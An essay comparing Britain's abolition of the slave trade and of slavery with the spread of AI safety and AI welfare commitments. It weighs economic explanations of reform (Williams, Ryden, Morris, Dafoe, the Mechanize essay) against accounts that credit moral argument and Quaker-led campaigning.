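# Will AI safety and AI welfare norms spread through moral argument or economic change?

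## What a costly moral reform is, and how Britain ended slavery

A costly moral reform is a change that people justify on moral grounds and that leaves those who adopt it materially worse off on balance. Such reforms are rare. The one that historians and social scientists debate most is Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 and of colonial slavery in 1833. They disagree mainly about its causes, and so about why people adopt a norm (a shared expectation about how to act, backed by approval, blame or law) that leaves them worse off. Some scholars credit moral conviction and the campaigns that spread it. Others credit economic change, and a third group credits political openings, when those in power needed the reformers' support.

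By the end of 2026, AI companies had made promises that limit what they do, some to protect people from AI and some to protect AI systems in case those systems can be harmed. If moral argument led Britain to end slavery against its own interests, it may also persuade companies and governments to make such promises when they stand to lose by them. If Britain acted only once slavery had stopped being profitable, a forecaster should watch costs and profits instead.

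### What counts as costly

The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape defined costly moral action in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), where they wanted to know why states almost never make large sacrifices for the good of foreigners. An action meets their definition if the state justifies it explicitly on moral grounds, if it harms the material interests of the state's own citizens on balance (wealth, lives and national security), and if many or most citizens recognise that it does some harm to those interests, even if they have only a vague idea how much. The policy's strongest supporters must also bear some of the burden. If a small group shifts the whole burden on to others, or profits from the policy, Kaufmann and Pape consider that group to have hijacked the state.

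Development aid with no strings attached counts as a costly moral action because the donor expects little trade in return, but aid that the recipient must spend on the donor's goods does not. The American liberation of occupied countries in the Second World War doesn't count either, since the United States had its own security at stake. British abolition easily qualifies on Kaufmann and Pape's figures, which make it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

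The test sorts policies by what they cost and how people justified them. Kaufmann and Pape concede that it leaves open why a policy's domestic supporters backed it. A member of Parliament could have voted for a ruinous and sincerely defended law simply to keep a seat. Applying the test also requires taking a side in the historical dispute. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery once the sugar colonies had lost their economic value, a claim now known as the decline thesis. If Williams was right, Britain gave up little, and abolition was not a costly reform. Kaufmann and Pape regard the thesis as discredited, but the argument about the sugar economy continues.

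### Four drivers that people run together

Explaining why Britain abolished slavery requires separating four possible causes. Moral argument changes what people think is right. An organised movement turns that belief into petitions, boycotts and votes. Elite persuasion wins over the ministers and legislators who can change the law, whatever their reasons for agreeing. Economic interest is the money each group stands to gain or lose.

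In Britain, moral condemnation of slavery, a mass movement against it and elite support for that movement arrived at different times. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but no significant constituency wanted to do anything about it before the early 1780s. The movement that followed lacked elite support for a time. In 1791 and 1792 about 390,000 people, slightly under a fifth of the adult male population, signed petitions against the slave trade, yet the trade continued for another fifteen years. So evidence that Britons condemned slavery doesn't show that their condemnation ended it, and the size of a campaign doesn't by itself explain a vote in Parliament.

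Revolts by enslaved people belong under more than one driver of abolition, because they reached lawmakers both as an argument and as a threat to property. Gelien Matthews, one of four historians who explained abolition in *History Today*, put the rebellions in Barbados (1816), Demerara (1823) and Jamaica (1831) near the centre of her explanation. Abolitionists cited the revolts in Parliament as proof that only justice could make the colonies secure.

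Economic change can bring about a reform in two different ways. First, it can make the old practice less profitable or less important to the country. Radburn argues, for example, that by 1787 Britain's growing trade with India was eclipsing Caribbean slavery, so ending slavery would not endanger the Empire. Second, it can leave the practice as profitable as ever but shift power to people whose living does not depend on it. Industrial and commercial growth enlarged Britain's urban middle classes, many of whom were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). Dissenters supplied most of the abolitionists' money and organisation. The three largest Dissenting denominations made up only about 6 per cent of adults in the mid-1830s, but Dissenters were about 21 per cent of voters after the electoral reform of 1832, according to an estimate used by Kaufmann and Pape.

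Historians who show that slavery was still profitable in 1807 or 1833 rebut only the first kind of economic explanation. In the second, the reformers may have been entirely sincere, but economic conditions determined which sincere people had influence. Much of the disagreement between "moral" and "economic" accounts of abolition looks less stark once we distinguish these two kinds of explanation.

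### From the abolition committee to the end of the Atlantic trade

Britain carried out two separate reforms, a generation apart. It first banned the slave trade, in which ships carried captives out of Africa for sale, and later abolished slavery itself, freeing the people planters already held and their children. The campaigners who founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, including Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp, wanted both reforms and targeted the trade because they believed it was the first step, according to UK Parliament's *1807 Abolition of the Slave Trade*. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, describes this as a deliberate tactic. The West India interest, made up of the planters, merchants and members of Parliament who defended British colonial slavery, treated any attack on slavery as an attack on property. The abolitionists also expected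 that ending the trade would improve the treatment of people already enslaved and gradually lead to the end of slavery.

The society published accounts of the trade, some by former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano. It also organised boycotts of slave-grown goods and petitioned Parliament. William Wilberforce, its leader in the House of Commons, first moved for abolition on 12 May 1789. The Commons rejected the proposal in 1791 by 163 to 88. A year later, with 519 petitions before it, the House voted 230 to 85 for abolition, but only after the Home Secretary, Henry Dundas, had inserted the word "gradual". The House of Lords then stalled, according to the timeline in the University of Innsbruck's *English Literature and Slavery 1772-1834*. Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793. The bill that failed in 1805 was the eleventh to fail in fifteen years, according to UK Parliament's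 *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in two steps. In May 1806 it passed a government bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. The bill looked like a wartime measure against Britain's enemies and drew little notice at first, but Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* estimates that it ended two-thirds to three-quarters of the trade. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, then introduced a bill to abolish the rest. The Lords passed it by 100 votes to 34 and the Commons, on 23 February 1807, by 283 to 16. It became law on 25 March.

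The 1807 Act (text in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*) outlawed buying, selling and carrying slaves from Africa from 1 May of that year, with a fine of £100 for each person traded and forfeiture of the ship. It also banned insuring slaving voyages, but it did not free anyone in the colonies. About 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies at the start of 1808, and Britain soon acquired more by annexing Trinidad and Demerara at the end of the Napoleonic Wars (Taylor 2020, *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*). Taylor writes that the anti-slavery movement was moribund for most of the fifteen years after the Act, though in 1814 it gathered a record 750,000 signatures urging the government to seek an international ban on the trade at the Vienna peace negotiations.

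By 1823, the better treatment of enslaved people that abolitionists had expected after 1807 had not come. On 15 May, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who now led the cause in the Commons, proposed that Parliament gradually abolish slavery itself. George Canning, the foreign secretary and leader of the House, answered with resolutions that promised progress but fixed no date. Taylor lists a former governor of the Bank of England and the government's chief whip among the members of the West India interest. But the interest had only between 35 and 56 committed votes in the mid-1820s, on the estimates Kaufmann and Pape collect, so it relied on sympathetic ministers and on conservatives who cared about property and empire.

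In November 1830 the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two aristocratic parties, took office under Earl Grey. Younger abolitionists who had lost patience with gradual abolition formed the Agency Committee in 1831 and demanded immediate freedom. That Christmas some 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica, and reports of the colonial authorities' brutal reprisals reached London. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote and abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", seats with few voters where planters had been able to place allies. At the election that followed, voters elected many candidates who had pledged to support emancipation. There were more than 200 according to Baker, and between 140 and 200 according to Kaufmann and Pape. Petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures reached Parliament in May 1833, and the Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on 28 August.

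That Act was a compromise that treated the owners generously. They shared £20 million in compensation, equal to 40 per cent of government spending that year, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. The Irish Statute Book's text of the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* shows that it abolished slavery from 1 August 1834 but made each enslaved person aged six or over an "apprenticed labourer", bound to work for the same master as before. Masters could keep field workers as apprentices until August 1840 and others until August 1838. The law capped a field worker's compulsory labour at 45 hours a week and required masters to supply food and clothing, but a master could still sell the right to an apprentice's labour. Bennett and Dawkins say the system covered 800,000 people in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape, and treat their unpaid work as a second instalment of compensation worth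 £27 million. Section 64 exempted some parts of the empire, including the East India Company's territories, according to Milestone Documents' *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies*. After another round of petitions and public meetings, the government ended apprenticeship for everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers.

Britain meanwhile tried to stop other countries' slave traders, which proved much harder than giving up its own trade. Under maritime law at the time, a slaver could escape a British patrol by hoisting another nation's flag, so Britain needed each seafaring state to sign a treaty letting the British navy search its ships. Most refused, or signed agreements too weak to matter. Kaufmann and Pape report that ships still carried an average of 525,000 captives per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. The navy kept a squadron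 off West Africa from 1819. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839 and of Brazilian ships in 1845, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. The United States accepted mutual search in 1862. The campaign succeeded in 1867, sixty years after the Act that began it, when Cuba, the last large importer, banned further imports. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign.

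### Safety commitments and welfare commitments

Two kinds of promise by AI developers raise the same question about motive. A safety commitment is a promise, policy or law that binds an AI developer to limit risks to people, including by delaying or withholding a model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to guard the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend.

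A welfare commitment is a promise, policy or law meant to protect AI systems themselves in case they can be harmed. For example, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, extends the company's rules to cover abusive behaviour toward its models from 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the ban applies to extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, not to ordinary frustration or research. Anthropic adopted it while still examining whether AI systems could be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A rule against pointless cruelty costs a company very little, but other welfare commitments, such as a six-week delay in a close commercial race, may cost it a good deal.

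Abolition is a much better parallel for AI welfare norms than for AI safety norms. Safety commitments mostly protect the people who make them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists the dangers as loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, all of which would affect a developer's own staff and shareholders along with everyone else. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave self-preservation as the reason for restraint: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By contrast, hardly anyone who voted for the 1807 Act was at risk of being enslaved. The Act protected Africans, as a welfare commitment would protect AI systems, and its adopters' main material role was to pay for it.

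Many abolitionists thought they were saving their own country as well as the enslaved. They believed in a God who punished whole nations, and James Stephen, one of their leading writers, told the public in 1807 that the source of England's wartime calamities lay in Africa and the West Indies. Kaufmann and Pape's test counts only material gains and losses, so it excludes this religious expectation.

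The difference changes the obstacle to adoption. A company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost, while its rivals share any safety benefit. Each company may therefore keep racing even if all would prefer a general slowdown, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. An enforceable agreement could remove much of that obstacle, because the companies want the same outcome. But an agreement among slave-trading nations would not have made abolition profitable for the planters, just as an agreement among AI companies would not make them better off for granting costly protections to AI systems. Like the liberation of Europe, some safety commitments may not be costly moral reforms, because the party making the sacrifice is also defending itself.

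## The case that economic change drives reform

Scholars who explain reform by economic change can accept that reformers are sincere. They argue that reformers win only once economic interests allow it. In 1944, Eric Williams made this case about British slavery. Later writers extended it to moral values in general, to competition between states and, in 2025, to AI.

### Williams on monopoly and the sugar colonies

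Williams wrote *Capitalism and Slavery* against historians, the most eminent being Reginald Coupland, who treated abolition as a victory of conscience over self-interest. According to David Beck Ryden's *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001), Coupland believed that Britain needed the slave system after it lost its North American colonies, and credited abolition to the single-mindedness of the evangelical campaigners known as the Saints. Williams replied that such historians had overstated the value of sugar to Britain, and therefore how much Britain sacrificed through abolition.

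Under the colonial system that Williams described, the Navigation Acts required planters to trade within the empire, and in return the planters got a protected British market where sugar cost more than on the Continent. The first growers in Barbados and Jamaica also had the best soil, and they made huge fortunes in the century after 1650. Williams argued in the first half of his book that profits from sugar and slave trading helped pay for Britain's early industry. In the second half he argued that the industrialists turned against the planters once they no longer needed them.

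He dated the decline of the sugar colonies from the American Revolution, though their troubles had begun earlier. Britain acquired Grenada, Dominica, St Vincent and Tobago after the Seven Years' War, over the objections of established planters, and their fresh soil added to the sugar supply. Ryden cites an estimate that British West Indian output more than doubled between 1750 and 1775. Then the war with the American colonists cut the islands off from their usual food supply. Prices of flour, corn and salted meat doubled, and 15,000 enslaved people died of famine in Jamaica between 1780 and 1787. By that time French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was growing sugar more cheaply than the British islands could.

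Williams thought the war did more lasting damage by discrediting the colonial bargain. Britain's trade with the United States flourished after independence, without a monopoly to protect it. Adam Smith had argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that such monopolies cost a country more than they brought in, and manufacturers came to agree. They wanted cheap food for their workers and the chance to sell to customers all over the world. The planters' monopoly raised the price of sugar in Britain and kept out Brazilian sugar, which Brazilians might have sold to pay for British cloth.

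Williams therefore treated three laws as stages of one attack on the West Indian monopoly: the abolition of the slave trade in 1807, the abolition of slavery in 1833 and the Sugar Duties Act of 1846. The 1846 act is his best evidence, because it phased out the tariff preference for colonial sugar and opened the British market to sugar that slaves grew in Brazil and Cuba. Parliament put cheap sugar ahead of its hostility to slavery. Yet in 1846 Britain was still paying for its West Africa squadron to suppress the slave trade, which is much harder to explain by support for free trade.

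Williams called the abolitionists the spearhead of the attack and their campaign one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time. But he argued that they could not have succeeded a hundred years earlier, when every important capitalist interest supported the colonial system. He also allowed that an interest can obstruct change long after it has lost its economic importance, because of the position it gained earlier. This helps him explain why slavery outlasted the American Revolution by half a century, but it also makes his thesis harder to test, since economic decline would be consistent with both prompt and long-delayed reform.

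### Ryden and the sugar glut

Most historians gave up the decline thesis after Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's trade with its sugar islands was at its height when Parliament banned the slave trade. Ryden accepts Drescher's trade figures but argues that the record sugar shipments were the planters' problem, because they were producing more than they could sell at a good price.

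Both Williams and Drescher had relied on sugar prices in London, which rose in the long run after the American war. Ryden gives two reasons to distrust those prices as a measure of what planters earned. First, merchant ships sailing to the Caribbean in wartime had to carry more cannon and crew and wait for convoys. London prices included these costs, so they could rise while incomes in Jamaica fell. Second, heavy war spending pushed up prices throughout the British economy. One West Indian agent complained in the early nineteenth century that British goods cost twice as much as they had twenty years before.

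Ryden avoided the shipping problem by collecting prices from sales made in Jamaica. When an estate's owner was absent, the law required the manager to swear to a yearly account of its produce, and some managers recorded what local buyers had paid. Most of Ryden's prices come from one western parish, Westmoreland, between 1760 and 1807. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell over the whole second half of the century, and between 1795 and 1807 it dropped by 10.5 shillings per hundredweight, or more than 40 per cent.

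Falling prices need not mean hardship if costs are falling too. Jamaican planters had adopted the plough and better irrigation, and Ryden accepts that such improvements may explain the long decline in sugar prices. He doubts that they explain the steep decline, because new varieties of cane had raised output less than planters hoped and few estates yet used steam power. He attributes the steep decline to competition between British and foreign growers, which began in the late 1790s. A tariff holds up the price of sugar only while the home market can absorb the crop. Once planters had a surplus to sell abroad, the Navigation Acts could no longer protect them.

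The 40 per cent drop looks less dramatic given that it is measured from 1795, during a boom. The slave revolution in Saint-Domingue had knocked out the world's largest sugar producer in the early 1790s and briefly driven up prices. The drop shows that planters were much worse off than they had recently been, but it does not show that their industry was dying.

But Ryden needs only the weaker claim that the glut made abolition tolerable at a time when other people were demanding it. Planters had always defended the slave trade as the source of labour for a growing industry. In a glut, more labour meant more sugar and lower prices, so a member of Parliament who worried about the colonies had less reason to vote for keeping the trade. In its synopsis of Ryden's 2009 book, Blackwell's presents this as a claim about persuasion, writing that the faltering sugar economy after 1799 "tipped the scales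 in favor of the abolitionist argument". Williams had made a cruder version of the same point when he wrote that overproduction in 1807 "demanded abolition".

Ryden's argument is weakest in its evidence that legislators reasoned this way. A review of the book in sehepunkte (2009), a German online journal of history reviews, called his case plausible but noted that it relies heavily on inferring what official speeches left unsaid, and that the economic argument for abolition played little role in the Commons debates. Ryden can answer that low prices worked by removing an objection, and that members seldom announce that they have dropped a concern. But members who had never cared about sugar prices would have been just as silent. Ryden has shown that the ban came when it would hurt planters less than usual, but not how many votes that changed. His argument also concerns the slave trade in 1807,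 not the freeing of slaves in 1833.

### Morris on energy and values

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, offered a much more general theory in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy determines how large it can grow and how it must organise work, which in turn favours some values over others. He compares societies by how much hierarchy and violence their members will accept. Foragers tend to resent anyone who tries to rule over them, but are fairly tolerant of violence. Farmers accept kings, lords and the authority of husbands, and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels reject political and sexual hierarchy, accept some inequality of wealth and strongly dislike violence.

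Morris opens the book with an old farmer he met in Greece in 1982. The man was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she was not riding, he replied that she didn't have a donkey. Nobody in the village seems to have found this odd. Morris thinks such people's values suited a world in which families lived by heavy manual labour on inherited land. He does not think they are worse than his readers or have missed an argument.

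Morris's theory relies on cultural evolution, in which people try out different ways of living and the groups whose values suit their circumstances grow at the expense of others. No one has to choose values for their usefulness. He thinks large farming societies could hardly do without forced labour, because they had few other ways to bring together large numbers of workers. Fossil fuels let machines replace muscle. Industrial economies did better with mobile, educated workers who had wages to spend, and the people who lived in them came to see slavery as monstrous.

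The history of cotton fits this account poorly. Steam-powered mills in Lancashire created an enormous demand for cotton, and planters in the American South met it with slave labour. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. For seventy years, the first fossil-fuel economy made slavery more profitable overseas, even as its own people petitioned against slavery. Morris can reply that his theory concerns centuries and whole societies, and that slavery did fall in the end. That is a fair defence, but a theory that cannot explain why abolition came in one decade rather than another is of limited use in forecasting whether a norm about AI will arrive in five years or fifty.

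In a reply printed with the book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that values can do the job Morris gives them only if the people who hold them believe they are true, and people who believe this will argue about them. Even if energy capture determines which values survive, people may still come to hold those values through moral argument.

### Dafoe's selection mechanism

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of technological determinism. Critics mostly use the term as an insult, for the belief that technology develops by its own logic and forces society to follow. Dafoe thought a defensible version needed a mechanism, and he proposed competition. Under his theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism, rivalry for wealth and military power confines societies and their technologies to a limited set of paths.

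States and firms organise themselves differently, for reasons that include religion, accident and moral conviction. Some of their practices produce more wealth or military strength than others. Where competition is hard, those that keep practices that make them weaker lose customers, territory or independence. Some disappear, while others foresee these losses and copy their stronger rivals, often despite hating what they copy. Eventually nearly every survivor has the stronger practice, and an observer might think they had all chosen it freely.

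Firearms in Japan illustrate the process. In the seventeenth century, after a long civil war, the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking and most contact with foreigners, and the samurai kept their swords and privileges. No outside power seriously challenged this order for two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1876 Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles and had forbidden most samurai to wear swords in public. Japan kept the old norm only as long as no outside power could punish it for doing so.

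This argument depends on whether abolishing slavery weakened the countries that did it and, if so, whether anyone was in a position to exploit the weakness. Whether the people involved were greedy or sincere makes no difference to it, which is its main advantage over Williams's. A selectionist can therefore agree with historians who show that abolitionists were sincere.

Selection of this kind works only under certain conditions, and it can fail at several points:

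- The losers must really lose. A monopolist, or a state with no dangerous neighbours, can afford an expensive principle for a long time.
- The practice must make a noticeable difference to strength. Competition does not remove a norm that costs a rich country a tiny part of its income, and where several arrangements work about equally well, people are free to choose among them on moral grounds.
- Rivals must be outside the reach of a common rule. If everyone has to obey the same law, obeying it puts nobody behind.
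- There must be enough time. Firms can go bankrupt in a year, but states may carry on with inefficient institutions for centuries.

Dafoe thinks scale matters most. Historians who study one invention or one company find people making choices that could have gone otherwise, while those who study whole continents over centuries find convergence. He argues that both groups may be right at their own scale. He also treats military and economic competition as one case of a wider process, because other pressures can select practices too.

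British policy after 1807 shows how one state's morality can become such a pressure. Spanish and Brazilian traders gained from Britain's withdrawal for decades, until the British navy's attacks in Brazilian harbours made the slave trade dangerous for Brazil. A norm that puts its followers at a disadvantage can therefore survive competition if its supporters are strong enough to reduce what their rivals gain by ignoring it. Dafoe's mechanism is better at explaining why Brazil gave way than why Britain spent money and lives to force it to.

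### The Mechanize essay on AI

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, apply this way of thinking to AI without Dafoe's qualifications. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain who can pick a destination. Barriers can only delay the stream. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation", and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide now.

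Barnett and colleagues first support this with evidence that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power for such a model became available. Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a standing army, though the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

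The second body of evidence concerns attempts to hold a technology back. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power plants, but it could burn coal and gas instead. Barnett and colleagues conclude that restraint is easy when a substitute lets people give something up without losing much. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test, because nothing else does what those weapons do, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but still failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The American government's campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

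They accept that the worldwide halt to human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They argue that AI, by contrast, offers advantages immediately and in nearly every kind of work, so companies will build systems that replace workers entirely, regardless of who objects, and any nation that abstains will fall far behind. They also welcome this outcome, partly for the medical advances they expect from it.

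Mechanize has a stake in the essay's conclusion because the company exists to automate jobs. According to Fortune, its website puts the wages of the world's workers at around $60 trillion a year. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said the essay showed clever people finding justifications for what they were already doing. Anyone who believes that arguments follow interests would expect this, and it doesn't make the argument wrong.

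Kulveit and Luke Drago raise better objections. Kulveit points out that humanity's ability to act together is not fixed, and that a civilisation which coordinated better could choose among the possible technologies. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. The essay's own examples are compatible with these objections. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that someone would have built a telephone by about 1876, but it isn't evidence about how governments would regulate telephone companies. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

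Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and that only giving it up altogether seems beyond human power. Most safety and welfare commitments are delays or rules about use. Anthropic's ban on pointless cruelty to its models, for example, doesn't require anyone to give up AI. The essay is therefore a strong argument against expecting a permanent ban on advanced AI, but a much weaker one against expecting costly rules about how companies build and treat it.

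### What the view predicts

If economic change drives reform, a norm should spread after it becomes cheaper to follow. For AI safety, that might happen because engineers find cheaper ways to test models, or because customers and insurers start to pay for caution. For AI welfare, companies should readily adopt protections that cost almost nothing but not those that slow a product down, unless, as some writers argue, granting AI systems certain rights would itself be profitable. If adoption instead follows a wave of moral concern while costs stay the same, the economic explanation is wrong about what comes first.

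The view also implies that people are more easily persuaded by an argument when accepting it wouldn't hurt them financially. A company that makes its money selling AI workers should be slow to accept the argument that those workers can suffer, and companies in other businesses should accept it sooner. Evidence that people's opinions match their financial interests is only weak support for the view, though, because almost any large group includes people who stand to gain from a reform. To test the view fairly, a forecaster has to name the beneficiaries in advance and then check whether they led the campaign or joined it late.

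Dafoe's mechanism yields the boldest prediction, that a norm will collapse under hard competition if it handicaps those who keep it. If so, a developer that delays its models while its rivals do not would shorten the delays, redefine them or fall behind. An agreement that binds every leading developer would last longer, until a company outside it catches up. Britain's slave-trade ban is a possible counterexample, because Britain kept it for sixty years while foreign planters went on importing captives. Whether it refutes the prediction depends on how much the ban cost and whether Britain was rich enough to absorb the loss.

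The clearest evidence against the whole view would be a reform that its adopters knew beforehand would be very expensive, and for which they had no cheap substitute. Their rivals would not have followed, and the adopters would have kept to the reform for longer than those rivals needed to take advantage. In AI, that could be a company in a close race that keeps an expensive commitment through several generations of models while competitors without one take its customers. A six-week delay is too short to be evidence for or against the view.

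## The case that moral argument and campaigning drive reform

A glut of sugar may have made it easier for Parliament to accept abolition, but people still had to campaign for it. Scholars who credit moral argument say that a few dissidents came to believe slavery was wrong, learned how to make other people care, and got Britain to act long before economic change alone would have ended slavery.

### How the abolitionists campaigned

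Quakers protested against slavery for a century before many other people took notice. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) examines this history for lessons that campaigners against animal farming could use. It cites William Edmundson, a missionary who spoke against slavery in 1676, and four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, who wrote a protest based on the Golden Rule in 1688. Several Quaker meetings condemned the slave trade in 1730. In 1761 the London Yearly Meeting, which governed the British Quakers, resolved to expel members who dealt in slaves.

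When the national campaign began in 1787, Quakers supplied most of its organisation. Nine of the abolition society's twelve founders were Quakers. They had correspondents in towns across the country, their own printer, and long practice at raising money and running committees. But they could not sit in Parliament, because they refused to swear the required oaths, and many Britons thought them odd, so they needed Anglicans such as Clarkson and Wilberforce to speak for the cause.

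Clarkson came to oppose the slave trade through an argument. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He won, and on the ride to London afterwards he decided that if what he had written was true, someone ought to end the trade. Two years later he was touring the slaving ports to collect evidence. He interviewed sailors and ships' surgeons, and in Liverpool he bought shackles and thumbscrews that a shop sold openly. He also copied the muster rolls, which recorded what had become of each ship's crew. Defenders of the trade said it trained seamen for the navy, and Clarkson used the rolls to show that it killed sailors at a far higher rate than other trades did. Anthis and Anthis recommend combining moral argument with appeals to self-interest in this way, provided the appeals are sound and the moral case stays foremost.

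The abolitionists' best-known image also relied on measurement. After a naval officer measured the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes* for the government, campaigners drew a plan of its decks with the captives to scale. The version that the London committee printed in 1789 showed 482 people lying side by side. The ship had carried more than 600 on an earlier voyage, so the traders had little basis for calling the picture exaggerated. The potter Josiah Wedgwood made medallions of a kneeling slave with the motto "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", and supporters wore them as jewellery.

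In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox urged families to stop buying West Indian sugar. He calculated that a household using five pounds a week could save one person from slavery or murder by giving up sugar for 21 months. Clarkson estimated that some 300,000 people joined the boycott. Women, who had no vote, could take part by changing what they served at tea. Anthis and Anthis doubt that consumer action achieves much by itself. They think it works best when it focuses on one symbol, such as sugar, and when campaigners present it as support for changing the law.

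Petitions brought the campaign to Parliament. More than 10,000 people signed one in Manchester at the end of 1787, when the town had around 50,000 inhabitants. Other towns copied Manchester, and petitions soon reached the Commons from all over the country. Drescher estimates that about a fifth of British men over fifteen signed in 1833. Women signed too, and one petition that year had 187,000 women's names on it. Most signatories could not vote, so petitions gave members of Parliament information that elections did not. Abolition would cost Britain a great deal, but people could sign a petition without giving anything up at the time, which may be why the petitions of 1792 drew more people than the boycott did.

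### MacAskill's argument that abolition was contingent

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argued that abolition was a great moral change that depended on what particular people chose to do. Slavery was profitable when the British campaigned against it, and it had existed in almost every part of the world. Enslaved people had always resisted it, but very few societies had produced a movement against slavery among people who benefited from it. If prosperity or ordinary decency were enough to start such a movement, we would expect to find many more of them in history.

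MacAskill gives much of the credit for abolition to the Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay, whom he calls a moral entrepreneur. Lay saw slavery firsthand in Barbados and then devoted himself to turning other Quakers against it. At a meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the people near him.

Lay is an awkward model for a campaigner, though. His fellow Quakers disowned him, and those in Philadelphia took another twenty years to begin disciplining members who bought and sold slaves. Anthis and Anthis warn that dramatic protests may not work until the public already supports the goal. Perhaps somebody had to go first and be ridiculed, but it is hard to tell from one case whether Lay hastened the change or was merely early.

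MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy writes that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, but he notes that Brown and MacAskill emphasise different kinds of contingency. Brown stresses political circumstances, because the loss of the American colonies made Britons unusually willing to hear proposals for reforming their empire. MacAskill stresses the choices that activists then made, though both think abolition depended on the circumstances as well as the activists.

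The difference in emphasis matters to anyone hoping to repeat the abolitionists' success, because on Brown's account a campaigner as able as Clarkson would probably have failed in 1760, no matter how many Britons already disliked slavery. Campaigners can seldom create a crisis that makes people listen, though they can prepare for one.

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to a change in moral views and leaves out revolution, war and the money that governments paid to slave owners. MacAskill makes Lay the hero of the chapter but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue. He treats slave revolts as important mainly because they encouraged or hindered moral change among other people. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill overstates how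 universal slavery was, since many cultures did without it and the early Stoics may have opposed it.

MacAskill anticipated some of this. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he says that a full account would need a separate book, and that he has picked out the part that is hardest to explain. It is not surprising that slaves rebelled, but it is surprising that people who gained from slavery attacked it. This is a good reason to study Quakers to learn why a movement arose in Britain, but not to learn why slavery ended. MacAskill treats these as separate questions, and Wyman-McCarthy notes that historians do too.

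In Schliesser's examples, slavery ended in different ways. The slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by fighting. The United States freed its slaves in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Even in Britain, where campaigners did the most, Parliament paid the owners to accept abolition. The British movement may therefore have been highly contingent while the end of slavery was less so, because rebels and armies could also end slavery. A reader who replied to Schliesser accepted that moral entrepreneurs were not sufficient and asked whether they were ever necessary.

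### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Most countries that abolished slavery after 1833 could look to Britain's example, and many were under British pressure, so their abolitions are much weaker evidence that slavery was doomed than they would be if each had happened independently. Anthis and Anthis point out that William Lloyd Garrison, a leader of the American movement, crossed the Atlantic to learn from the British campaigners.

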